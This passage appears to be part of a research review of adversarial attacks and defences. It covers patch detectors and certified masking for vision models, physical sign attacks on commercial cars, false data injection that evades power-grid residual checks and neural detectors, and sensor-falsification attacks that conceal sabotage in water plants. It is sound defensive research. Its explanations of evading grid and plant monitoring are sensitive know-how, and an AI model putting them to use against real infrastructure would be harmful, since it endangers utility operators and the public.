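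Jedi slides a small window over the picture and marks the places where the entropy exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the picture, because a street or a forest contains more detail than a clear sky. Jedi then discards scattered marks, which mostly come from edges, and an autoencoder expands the remaining ones into the full shape of a patch. Jedi fills this area with colours from the surrounding pixels.

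Jedi located 87% to 93% of the patches in three tests, but only 38.8% in a fourth, where the patches were made to resemble natural images. An older method that looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels located 73% of these natural-looking patches. Tarchoun and colleagues report an average of 90% for Jedi, which matches the first three tests. Including the fourth lowers the average to 78%. Jedi still corrected up to 76% of the errors that the natural-looking patches caused, perhaps because a mask can disable a patch even if it misses part of it or extends beyond it.

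An informed attacker can limit the patch's entropy during optimisation. Tarchoun and colleagues found that such patches escaped detection but lost much of their effect. How much they lose probably depends on the attack method. In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) argue that smooth patches can get past detectors that rely on fine detail.

The choice of threshold is another weak point. *Saliuitl Ensemble Salience Guided Recovery of Adversarial Patches against CNNs* (2025) criticises earlier defences for using a fixed threshold on a single characteristic, such as entropy or the activity of the network's inner layers. *SpaNN* (2025) instead applies a range of thresholds and is designed to detect several patches in the same image.

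### Learning to find and remove patches

Liu and colleagues trained a network, the segmenter, to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch, without choosing in advance a characteristic to look for. A second step completes the patch's shape, and the system blacks out that shape before passing the picture to the object detector.

The segmenter was first trained on 55,000 adversarial pictures made in advance, much as in adversarial re-training. It was then trained on new patches made against its own current version, which is adversarial training in the strict sense. With only the first stage, the object detector scored 18.7% under an informed attack, little better than the 14.4% without a defence. The second stage raised this to 40.5%. That stage also changed the target of the patches from the object detector to the segmenter, so the gain does not come only from renewing the examples.

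Shape completion raised the score further, to 44.0%. For example, if the defender knows that patches are 10 by 10 pixel squares and allows the segmenter to be wrong about 20 pixels, the system covers every 10 by 10 square that differs from the segmenter's marks in at most 20 places. If the segmenter finds 85 of the patch's 100 pixels and marks nothing else, the true square differs in 15 places, so the system covers it completely. This coverage is guaranteed only if the segmenter makes at most 20 errors, and nothing guarantees that it will stay within that limit under attack.

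Liu and colleagues also tested the method on 138 real photographs of six printed patches, each designed to make an object detector report a particular object. The attacks succeeded in 7.97% of the photographs (11) without the defence and 2.17% (3) with it. The attackers had made the patches for other object detectors and without knowledge of the defence, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a determined attacker.

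Chiang and colleagues' method, adversarial pixel masking, trains a similar network without labels for the patches' locations. The network produces a mask, the system multiplies the picture by the mask, and an unchanged object detector processes the result. Training adjusts the network to produce masks that give the best detections on both clean and attacked pictures. The attack used in training can compute gradients through both the mask network and the detector.

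On COCO, this raised mean average precision under attack from 26.1% to 46.8%, while precision on clean pictures fell only from 52.3% to 52.0%. Adversarially training the object detector itself gave 41.9% under the same attack. But the strongest attack ran for only 30 steps. Rao and colleagues' patch-trained classifier lost much of its accuracy when the attack ran longer, and the same might happen here.

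### Checking that an object moves like what it seems to be

A different approach checks whether the network's outputs are consistent with each other, without examining the pixels. Man and colleagues' system, PercepGuard, uses the fact that people and cars differ in shape and movement. For each object, an object detector and a tracker supply a label and a series of bounding boxes, the rectangles drawn around the object in successive frames. A second network receives only the position, height and width of these boxes and predicts the kind of object. If the prediction differs from the label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second.

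On recorded driving videos, PercepGuard had a false-alarm rate of 5%. The attacks used patches to make the object detector mistake cars for people, and PercepGuard detected nearly all of them when the attacker didn't account for it. Attackers who knew about PercepGuard also tried to change the detector's bounding boxes from wide to upright. Their largest patches, which could cover the whole back of most cars in the videos, reduced the detection rate to 85.7%.

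Man and colleagues then gave PercepGuard the speed of its own car and the relative speed of the object. A box that keeps pace with a fast car is unlikely to contain a pedestrian, whatever its shape. In a driving simulator, PercepGuard detected 99.4% of attacks by informed attackers, with a false alarm rate of about 8%. Detection fell to 97.9% when the attacker also falsified the relative speed, 85.3% when the attacker falsified the car's own speed, and 72.7% when the attacker falsified both. The 85.7% detection rate without speed readings came from real videos and the 99.4% from simulated ones, so the speed readings may not explain the whole increase.

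In tests with a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, including some by attackers who knew about the defence. Other teams report less favourable results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) built 147 attack sequences and measured an F1 score of 0.781. The F1 score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

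*FlyTrap* (2025) describes a physical attack that pulls an autonomous tracking system closer to its target. A version designed to stay consistent over time reduced PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%, below the 5% of ordinary objects it had falsely flagged. The test used the released PercepGuard model in scenes with a single tracked object, while PercepGuard's designers had evaluated it in traffic, so some of the drop may come from the change of setting.

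PercepGuard also has little to check when an attack leaves the label correct. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) moved the bounding boxes slightly to mislead the software that predicts where other vehicles will go, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

Newer systems check more properties at once. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's estimated components, and reports that informed attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on object tracking. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassified objects, with attention to how quickly vehicles need results. *AD²* proposes a classifier that looks for disagreement between successive frames and between cameras with overlapping views. Comparing cameras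 should work best when someone has tampered with one camera's images. It may miss a real sticker, which appears in the right place in both views.

### False alarms at 30 frames a second

If every frame counts separately, a 1% false-alarm rate at this speed produces 18 false alarms a minute, or 1,080 an hour. SentiNet's 9.8% rate on filmed frames would produce about 10,600 an hour, and Jujutsu's 0.67% rate about 720. PercepGuard checks tracked objects, so its number of false alarms depends on how many objects the car passes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a car that passes 200 objects an hour would get ten false alarms an hour.

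Real attacks are presumably rare, so most alarms would be false. Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains a patch, and the detector catches 98.5% of patches with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every patch it caught.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) suggests raising an alarm only if the anomaly lasts for a series of frames, just as object trackers ignore brief gaps in detection. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring two suspicious frames in a row would reduce 1,080 false alarms an hour to about 11, and requiring three would leave about one every nine hours. But successive frames look almost the same, so a brightly patterned poster that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably do so in the next.

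Waiting for several detections in a row also lets some attacks through. SentiNet's detection rate for the printed patch was 93.7%, so if its misses were independent, it would detect the patch ten times in a row only 52% of the time. A majority vote over ten frames tolerates a few misses, and Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet made no errors on the banana videos with such a vote. But the video without the patch had 610 frames, about 20 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is far too short to estimate the number of false alarms in an hour of driving.

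### A guarantee from two rounds of masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) present *PatchCleanser*, a method that works with any image classifier and always returns a label instead of raising an alarm. For some pictures, they can prove that no patch up to a chosen size, anywhere in the picture, can make that label wrong.

The defender first prepares a set of masks such that, for any allowed patch, at least one mask hides it completely. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For example, a 32 by 32 pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture. With six mask positions in each direction, s is 33, so the defender needs 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels.

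PatchCleanser then classifies the picture in up to two rounds:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority's, keep it in place and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the resulting labels agree with the first mask's label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

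The proof's one condition is that the classifier labels the patch-free picture correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely. The masked picture is then identical to the clean picture with the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. If all the labels in the first round agree, they must therefore all be correct.

If the labels disagree, PatchCleanser discards any minority label that is wrong. The mask that produced it cannot have hidden the whole patch, but one of the second masks does. The classifier then gives the correct label, so the labels cannot all agree on the wrong one. A correct minority label from a mask that hides the patch always passes, because every second mask is added to a picture without adversarial pixels. The only remaining risk is a wrong majority label, but then the mask that hides the patch has given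 a correct minority label, which PatchCleanser returns before it reaches step 3.

Agreement between masks does not by itself prove that the label of a new picture is right, because the proof also depends on how the classifier handles the clean picture. The defender can check that only on test pictures with known labels. The share of test pictures that meet the condition is the certified accuracy. Accuracy stays at least this high under any attack within the chosen limits, so nobody has to guess how strong an informed attack might be.

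On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the picture, certified accuracy was 62.1%, up from 26.0% for the best earlier method. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. The next table shows how the guarantee changes with the patches the attacker may use. Its last two rows come from a sample of 500 pictures.

| Patches the attacker may use | Certified accuracy |
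|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Any one rectangle up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

The method is slow. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds per picture, while a camera at 30 frames a second delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but also lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames or running the masks in parallel on several processors.

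An older masking method, Minority Reports, is guaranteed only to either give the correct label or raise an alarm. This weaker guarantee let it certify up to 74.3% of the pictures, but an attacker can make it refuse to answer every time. When Xiang and colleagues set both methods to a clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified about 60%, so the weaker guarantee brought no clear benefit in that comparison.

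Later work keeps the two rounds of masks. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) focuses on training the classifier to cope with masked pictures. To reduce computation, *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a network's intermediate features instead of the pixels. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the guarantee to pictures with several objects, each with its own label, and still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for pictures with one label.

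The guarantee holds only if the patch fits the defender's assumptions, so the proof fails if the patch is larger than expected or has a shape that no mask covers. Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on one stop sign, and a mask large enough to hide them all would also hide much of the sign. Adversarial clothing can cover most of a person. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) also describes attacks that place a transparent film in front of the lens, which can affect the whole picture and leave no clean area to rely on.

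### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions, although the attackers did not know how the system worked. That result came from one system, and a much broader test has since produced different results.

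*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four car models from popular brands. The researchers recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from the network, made stickers using two publicly available object detectors, and drove each car past the signs three times. Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked every time, and the other 28 never did. This gave a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested whether the attacks transferred between academic models.

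Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car. In the original papers, these two methods transferred to other models only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time. Some commercial systems may therefore be more vulnerable than academic ones, and an attacker who can try stickers on a particular model of car could look for one that works.

After seeing a sign for one second, three of the four cars still had it in spatial memory when the researchers had hidden it for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from these cars must therefore succeed every time the system could detect it. If the system has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack has a 90% chance of succeeding each time, the sign stays hidden on only 35% of approaches. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there, because one success is enough. With a 10% chance of success at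 each of the same ten moments, the false sign would register 65% of the time.

When the researchers took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, roughly, to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Memory cannot explain all the attacks' failures on the road, because the one car without it was never fooled and the car that missed the stop signs had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the models used to make the stickers probably matter as well.

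The tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles an hour. They suggest that a sticker copied from a published paper is unlikely to hide a sign from a randomly chosen car, but a sticker developed for one model might still work. The tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so they don't show how often a false sign would fool these cars, although the cars' memory makes that the easier attack.

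## Re-training and detection in power grids

Grid operators check meter readings against the laws of electricity, but an attacker who knows the grid can forge readings that pass the check. A neural network can catch most of these forgeries unless the attacker also adjusts them to fool the network. In the most direct test of the two defences, adversarial training raised the share of adjusted forgeries caught from 4–19% to 15–64%. An attempt at adversarial detection failed. Reported detection rates for newer defences exceed 90%, but mostly against attackers who don't know about the defences.

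### State estimation and the residual check

A control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it estimates the rest from the readings it has. Most neural detectors for this task have been tested with a simplified description of the grid, the DC model. Its unknowns are the voltage angles at the grid's connection points, or buses, and its readings are mostly the power flows in the lines. A linear equation connects the two:

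z = Hx + e

Here z holds the m readings, x holds the n unknown angles (the grid's state), and e holds the measurement errors. The matrix H depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more readings than unknowns, so the operator computes the state that fits them best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The operator then calculates Hx̂, the readings expected in the estimated state, and subtracts it from the actual readings, z, to get the residual, z − Hx̂. If the residual's 2-norm exceeds a threshold, the operator treats the readings as faulty and removes them.

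Suppose three buses form a triangle. One is the reference, with an angle of zero, and the other two have unknown angles x₁ and x₂. If every line has the same simple properties, the three line meters read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so the first reading must equal the sum of the other two, as in the ammeter example. Angles of 10 and 6 give readings of 10, 6 and 4, the same numbers as in that example. An attacker who adds 1 to each reading reports 11, 7 and 5, which no state can produce. With equal weights, the best estimate of the angles is 11.33 and 6.67, which would give readings of 11.33, 6.67 and 4.67. The residual has a 2-norm of 0.58, which is enough to raise an alarm if the meters' normal errors are smaller.

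An attacker who knows H can avoid leaving this trace by choosing a false change c to the state and adding a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack. In the example, c = (1, 1) gives a = (1, 1, 0). The operator receives 11, 7 and 4, estimates angles of 11 and 7, and finds no residual. Liu, Ning and Reiter described this false data injection attack in 2009. In a simulated grid with 14 buses, *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* found that the attack changed the residual by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is computer rounding error. The false estimate can distort electricity prices, hide a line failure or lead the operator to cut off customers unnecessarily.

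Most attackers control only some of the meters, so a has to be zero for the others. This constraint is easier to handle with the equivalent condition Ba = 0, where B = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ − I. The attacker solves this equation using only the columns of B for the compromised meters.

The DC model approximates the full AC model, in which the readings are a non-linear function h of the state. In the AC model, an injection that leaves the residual unchanged has the form h(x′) − h(x), where x′ is the false state. An injection designed with the DC model generally leaves some residual in an AC check. Tests that use the DC model throughout therefore make the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice.

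### A neural detector and an attack on it

The residual check shows only whether some state could have produced the readings. A neural network trained on past readings can also estimate whether that state is normal. In *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained such a detector on a standard simulated grid with 118 buses, then attacked it and tested several defences. The same five researchers had left this test to future work in ConAML.

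Their data consisted of 30,000 sets of 186 meter readings, and they added injections that pass the residual check to half of the sets. The injections averaged about 5% of the real readings by the 1-norm. The attacker controlled between 70 and 100 meters. The minimum was 70 because, with 186 readings and 117 unknown angles, an injection that passes the check is guaranteed to exist only if the attacker controls more than 69 meters.

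The network classified 98.9% of the test readings correctly and detected 98.6% of the false ones, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. If it classified a new set of readings every four seconds, it would raise about seven false alarms an hour.

The attacker starts with false readings that pass the residual check and looks for a further change v that makes the network label them legitimate. The search follows ConAML's procedure and computes the gradient on the detector itself. The step size is the largest change one step makes to any reading.

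This is a white-box attack, and the attacker also knows H. The gradient depends on all 186 readings, so the attacker needs to see the uncompromised meters too. v can be any size.

### Partial protection from adversarial training

Li and colleagues used adversarial training in the strict sense. For each batch, they generated new adversarial readings, corrected them to obey the physical laws, labelled them false and added them to the training data. The attack in the final test computed its gradients on the trained network, so it was adapted to this defence. The table gives recall, the share of adversarial readings that the network still caught.

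| Compromised meters | Plain, step 0.1 | Adversarially trained, step 0.1 | Plain, step 1.0 | Adversarially trained, step 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.9% | 15% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 80 | 18.9% | 43.1% | 10.9% | 47.2% |
| 85 | 7.0% | 63.9% | 3.9% | 62.9% |
| 90 | 12.9% | 62.2% | 5.9% | 69.3% |

Adversarial training helped in every case, but between 31% and 94% of the attacks still got through. Surprisingly, it helped least with 75 compromised meters, where the attacker has the least freedom. The physical laws leave at least 6 independent ways to change 75 meters, compared with at least 21 for 90 meters. After adversarial training, accuracy on inputs without adversarial changes was 96.5%, down from 98.9%.

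Another defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first. Its recall ranged from 1% or less to 58%, with no clear pattern across settings.

Li and colleagues considered adversarial training impractical for large grids because it took about 650 seconds, compared with 10 for ordinary training. This 65-fold increase is far larger than the eightfold increase for seven-step PGD on images, and they attribute much of it to correcting each example to obey the physical laws. The low recall is a more serious problem than the training time, which was only about 11 minutes on a desktop computer and hardly rules out the method for a grid of this size.

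Adversarial training also made the successful attacks larger. With 90 compromised meters and a step size of 1.0, the total false data had a 2-norm of 178 against the plain network and 1,496 against the adversarially trained one. Almost all of the larger injection came from v, which had a 2-norm of 1,486. An attacker who wants a particular false price therefore loses control over the result, but a saboteur who only wants a large error gets one eight times bigger. Li and colleagues recognised this and left it as an open problem.

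The recall figures are harder to interpret because the attacker's changes have no size limit. Adversarial training on images searches for the worst change within a fixed set, but this attacker can keep altering the readings until the network makes an error or the steps run out. The possible changes include v = −a, which cancels the injection and restores the true readings. In the triangle example, the attacker would change 11, 7 and 4 back to 10, 6 and 4. A perfect detector has to accept those readings, so an unlimited attacker could reduce even its recall to zero without doing any harm. Recall would be more informative if it counted only the forgeries that still shift the estimated state by a damaging amount.

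### Why the separate detector failed

For adversarial detection, Li and colleagues followed the approach of Metzen and colleagues and trained an auxiliary network to distinguish false readings from adversarial versions of the same readings. They tried different network designs and settings, but training did not converge.

They attribute this to the physical laws. The original injection a satisfies Ba = 0, and the total injection a + v must satisfy the same condition or the residual check will catch it. Adversarial readings are therefore a special kind of false reading. They lie on a manifold similar to that of ordinary false readings, so the two kinds occupy much the same region of the space of possible readings. A two-dimensional map of the data supported this, with adversarial and ordinary false readings overlapping and ordinary false readings separate from legitimate ones.

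However, an operator needs to separate legitimate readings from all false ones, adversarial or not, because every false reading should raise an alarm. The map suggests that this may be possible, although such maps can distort distances. Adversarial training of the original detector is closer to this task, and it partly succeeded.

The shared physical law is also a weak explanation for the failure. Legitimate readings from two different states differ by some Hc too, so they obey the same law, yet the original network separated legitimate from false readings with 98.9% accuracy. It separates the two kinds of false reading as well, labelling 98.6% of the ordinary ones false and, with a step size of 0.1, between 81% and 96% of the adversarial ones legitimate. Swapping the names of its two outputs would turn it into the auxiliary detector the researchers were trying to train, so the failure probably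 came from the training procedure.

An attacker who knew about such a detector could still easily evade it by searching for readings that fool both networks, as in Carlini and Wagner's attacks. Li and colleagues did not get far enough to test this, so their experiment provides little evidence on whether a better adversarial detector could protect a grid.

### Random padding

Li and colleagues proposed a different defence, which puts a random number of zeros before the readings and fills the remaining places after them with zeros. If the network expects five inputs, the readings 10, 6 and 4 can become (10, 6, 4, 0, 0), (0, 10, 6, 4, 0) or (0, 0, 10, 6, 4). The network trains on readings in all these positions, and the operator picks a new position at random for each set of readings.

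A change v designed for one position may not work in another. If the padded input has P values, there are P − m + 1 possible positions. If v works in only one of them, the detection rate should be

1 − 1/(P − m + 1)

With three positions, this is two thirds. The measured rates did not follow the formula exactly, because some changes worked in several positions. Recall still rose sharply after the first one or two zeros and then more slowly. Without adversarial changes, accuracy settled at around 96% and recall at around 95%. This implies about 3% false alarms, or 27 an hour if the network classifies a set of readings every four seconds.

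The attacker in this test did not account for the random positions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design v for several positions at once, though they expect this to take more work and weaken the attack. An attacker could average the gradient over all the positions, since there are few enough of them, much as Carlini and Wagner did against dropout. Until someone tries this against padding, the high recall shows only that padding stops attacks that don't account for it.

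Two follow-ups also did not test attacks that take the padding into account. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) trained the network on several padded versions of each set of readings. This kept accuracy from falling as the padding grew, which matters on small grids with few readings. They tested the defense against random noise, one shared noise pattern, and noise built up from repeated Gaussian draws.

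Some of the forgeries in the 2023 tests might have been detectable without a neural network. On the 118-bus grid, the attacker controlled 12, 26 or 35 meters, far fewer than the 70 that guarantee some injection can pass the residual check. The three attacks also have no step that makes the noise satisfy the physical laws, so the residual check alone might remove many of the false readings.

Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, replaced the zeros with realistic values. For each set of readings, the method finds the inputs that matter least to the classification and draws the padding from those inputs' usual distributions. The table gives the share of adversarial readings detected on four standard grids.

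| Defence | 14 buses | 30 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 30.4% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Distillation | 45.7% | 42.6% | 40.2% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial training | 62.0% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| Zero padding | 93.5% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 95.0% |
| Realistic padding | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training again gave partial protection. It took 35 seconds instead of 10, so it need not take as long as the 650 seconds in the earlier test. Padding with realistic values worked no clearly better than padding with zeros. The comparison with adversarial training is uneven, because the attacker knew the network and its training data but not the padding. Riya and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work but expected the defence to hold against them.

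They support that expectation with a proof sketch that does not work. They add the padding to H as extra columns and conclude that an injection with Ba = 0 will generally fail the new condition. But extra columns can only enlarge the set of vectors that H can produce, so every injection of the form Hc that passed before still passes. In practice, the operator applies the padding only to the neural network's input, which leaves the residual check unchanged.

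### Attacks from generative networks

Attackers can also train a generative network on past readings to produce the forgeries. Razzaque and Hira (2026) compared twenty such generators in *GenAI-FDIA*. On a 14-bus grid, at least 86.6% of each generator's injections passed the residual check.

On a 30-bus grid, Razzaque and Hira's method of enforcing the physical laws did more harm than good when they applied it to normalised readings. Normalising means subtracting each meter's average and dividing by its spread, and generators usually work with readings in this form. Converting the corrected values back to ordinary units broke the laws again, and the share that passed the check fell from about 55% to less than 2%.

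The remedy was to convert first and then replace the injection a with the nearest one of the form Hc:

c = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀa

In the triangle example, this turns the detectable injection (1, 1, 1) into (1.33, 0.67, 0.67), which obeys the law. The share that passed rose to 100%, as the algebra guarantees. Defenders who generate training examples must also make them obey the law, or their network will learn from examples that the residual check would remove anyway. The generators were not optimised against a neural detector, so the result does not show how well adaptive attacks would work against one.

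A detector trained on one kind of false data injection can be useless against another. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, trained three detectors on classical injections and tested them on injections from three deep-learning generators, using AC models of two grids. All three detectors had F1 scores of at least 96% on classical injections, but the neural network detector scored 0% on the generated ones in all six combinations of generator and grid.

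The forgeries nevertheless left a simple trace, because their readings fit the physical laws too well. A generator trained to minimise squared error learns to output averages, so it leaves out the random noise of real meters. If a meter reads 3.97, 4.02 and 4.01 under the same conditions, the generator will tend to produce 4.00. On the 118-bus grid, the residual check's statistic had a median of 355 for real readings and between 8 and 16 for forged ones.

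The ordinary check looks only for large residuals and caught at most 5% of these attacks. Liu and colleagues added a check for unusually small residuals, which raised detection to 89–99% with about 4% false alarms. They also tested whether an attacker could evade the new check by stopping the generator's training early, while its residuals were still in the normal range. The new check caught at least 61% of the attacks at every training stage they reported, and at least 73% whenever the ordinary check had become ineffective.

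The new alarm was not tested against an attacker who knows about it. An obvious countermeasure would be to add random noise of the usual size to the forged readings. The alarm also misses the classical injection a = Hc, because adding it to real readings leaves their noise, and therefore the residual, unchanged.

### When the training data includes the new attack

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* gives the broadest test of detectors trained on ready-made attack examples. The researchers simulated a 300-bus grid with a year of real demand data and tested ten detectors against eight attacks. Each detector was trained on labelled examples of all eight, including the paper's new attack. This resembles adversarial re-training, except that most of the examples were not designed to fool a detector.

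The new attack adds a change that roughly follows the relations it has learned between power and voltage, and that a second network cannot easily tell from normal data. It evaded the ten detectors 84.3% of the time on average, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, and passed the main residual check 83.5% of the time. Even if a detector and the residual check caught entirely different forgeries, about 68% would have evaded both on average.

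Training on examples helped more against other attacks. One attack, based on the kind of generator that defeated Liu and colleagues' neural network, evaded the ten detectors only 11.7% of the time when the attacker controlled every sensor. Those detectors had trained on examples of it, while Liu and colleagues' network had trained only on classical injections. The comparison is loose because the grids and detectors also differed.

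Giving some detectors measures of how well the readings fit the AC equations also helped. An iterative gradient attack computed on a substitute detector evaded one ordinary network 90.0% of the time, but only 11.8% of the time after the researchers added this information. But that attack was not designed to satisfy the equations. The new attack, which roughly satisfies them, still evaded the strongest physics-informed detector 73.8% of the time.

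An attacker who controlled 9 of the 87 buses with sensors evaded the detectors 82% of the time, and the resulting errors in estimated demand at individual buses added up to 16% of all demand. This attacker had no access to the detectors. An adaptive attack, optimised against a particular detector, would probably evade it even more often.

### Estimating the state with a neural network

A defence can also try to limit the damage from false readings instead of detecting them. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, trained a neural network on only normal readings to estimate the grid's state. Its loss combines the error in the estimated voltages and angles with a penalty for breaking the AC equations, and the weight of each part is learned during training.

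On false readings from a 118-bus grid, the network's estimates were on average 55% closer to the true state than those of a version with fixed weights. The attacks searched a zone of 10 to 16 buses for the largest false change that stayed inside the residual limits. They did not use the network's gradients, so they were not adaptive. The average error also covers all 118 buses, most of them outside the attacked zone, so it understates the error that remains inside the zone.

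This defence has a drawback that more training data may not remove. The false readings describe another grid state that is almost physically possible, and the network performs well when its estimate stays near the true state. If the grid really moved to that other state, the readings would be much the same, and the network's estimate might wrongly stay almost unchanged.

### Tests over time and adaptive attacks

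A single set of readings may look normal even when the state is changing abnormally. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* compares two ways of using the estimated states. One, a temporal test, predicts the next state from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. An attacker can evade it by shifting the state slowly enough for the forecast to adapt.

The other test learns which combinations of angles normally occur together and measures how far a new estimate lies from them. A slow change does not evade it, because the result depends on how far the state has moved, not how fast. On the 118-bus grid, with a 5% false-alarm target, the test detected every attack that shifted an angle by at least 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48%, compared with 14% for the temporal test. But an attacker who shifts the state along a normal pattern,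 for instance imitating an ordinary rise in demand, could evade it too.

Monitoring network traffic helped little against false values. In real grid traffic, a detector that used only message headers caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the reported values, which the headers do not contain.

This is the only later study described here that used adaptive attacks. Its main detector is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which classifies combined meter and traffic data as normal or as one of five attacks. The detector's average F1 score across the six classes was 0.96 when the researchers shuffled the data before testing, and 0.88 when they trained the detector on earlier data and tested it on later data. An adaptive attack reduced the score to 0.67, and a joint version of the attack reduced it to 0.34.

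Adversarial training and randomised smoothing recovered part of the loss. These adaptive attacks are not feasible on a real grid, but an attack consistent with the physical laws of the 14-bus grid exposed the same weakness.

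## Re-training and detection in water plants and other industrial systems

In tests on water systems, attackers could usually hide a physical attack from a neural detector by falsifying three or four well-chosen sensors. Separate checks of physical relations stop many attacks that ignore them, but attackers who take the checks into account have got past them. The evidence on re-training is limited, and none of the tests below tries a new attack that also obeys the plant's physical rules against a re-trained detector.

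### Two kinds of alarm

In a typical plant, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves. They pass the readings to a central supervisory system, where a neural network checks them for anomalies. Recordings of attacks are scarce, so the network usually learns only from normal operation. It either predicts the next readings from recent ones, or compresses the current readings and reconstructs them. A large difference between its output and the actual readings suggests that something is wrong.

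Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector that uses an autoencoder and averages the squared errors over all n sensors:

e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a reading and x̂ᵢ its reconstruction. The alarm sounds when this average stays high over a short period. Averaging can hide a large error in one sensor. With 43 sensors, a single reading that differs from its reconstruction by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds only 0.5²/43, or about 0.006, to the average.

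Other detectors keep a running sum of each sensor's errors. At every step they add the new error and subtract a small allowance, but never let the sum fall below zero. If the allowance is 0.1, five successive errors of 0.3 bring the sum from zero to 1.0, so a small but persistent error can still raise the alarm.

Many plants also have a rule checker, often inside the controllers. The SWaT testbed has 23 rules that relate its sensors to its pumps and valves. One requires the first tank's inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the water level falls to 500 mm.

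Suppose an attacker closes this valve to run the tank dry. Readings that show the low level and the closed valve break the rule. If the attacker reports the valve as open, the readings satisfy the rule, but the neural network may predict a rising level. To stay hidden, the attacker needs readings that fit both the rule and the network's prediction.

### Hiding an attack with a few sensors

Erba and colleagues compared three ways of hiding a physical attack from the autoencoder:

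- A replay attack sends old readings from normal operation.
- A search attack uses full knowledge of the detector. It finds the sensor with the largest error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps any change that lowers the error.
- A learned attack passes the readings through an autoencoder, as in the ConAML comparison. It needs intercepted normal data but no access to the detector.

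The data came from BATADAL, a simulated city water network with 43 variables, and from 82 sensors in WADI, a real water-distribution testbed. The table gives the share of attack records that the detector still flagged.

| Attack | Sensors falsified | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | None | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | All | 0% | 7% |
| Search | All | 14% | 7% |
| Learned | All | 14% | 31% |
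| Replay | Those of one controller | 36% | 64% |
| Search | Those of one controller | 34% | 12% |
| Learned | Those of one controller | 34% | 36% |

Replaying old readings from every sensor hides an attack well because those readings agree with each other, but replaying only some can create contradictions with the rest. In one series of tests on BATADAL, replay caused more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 variables. Erba and colleagues concluded that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings.

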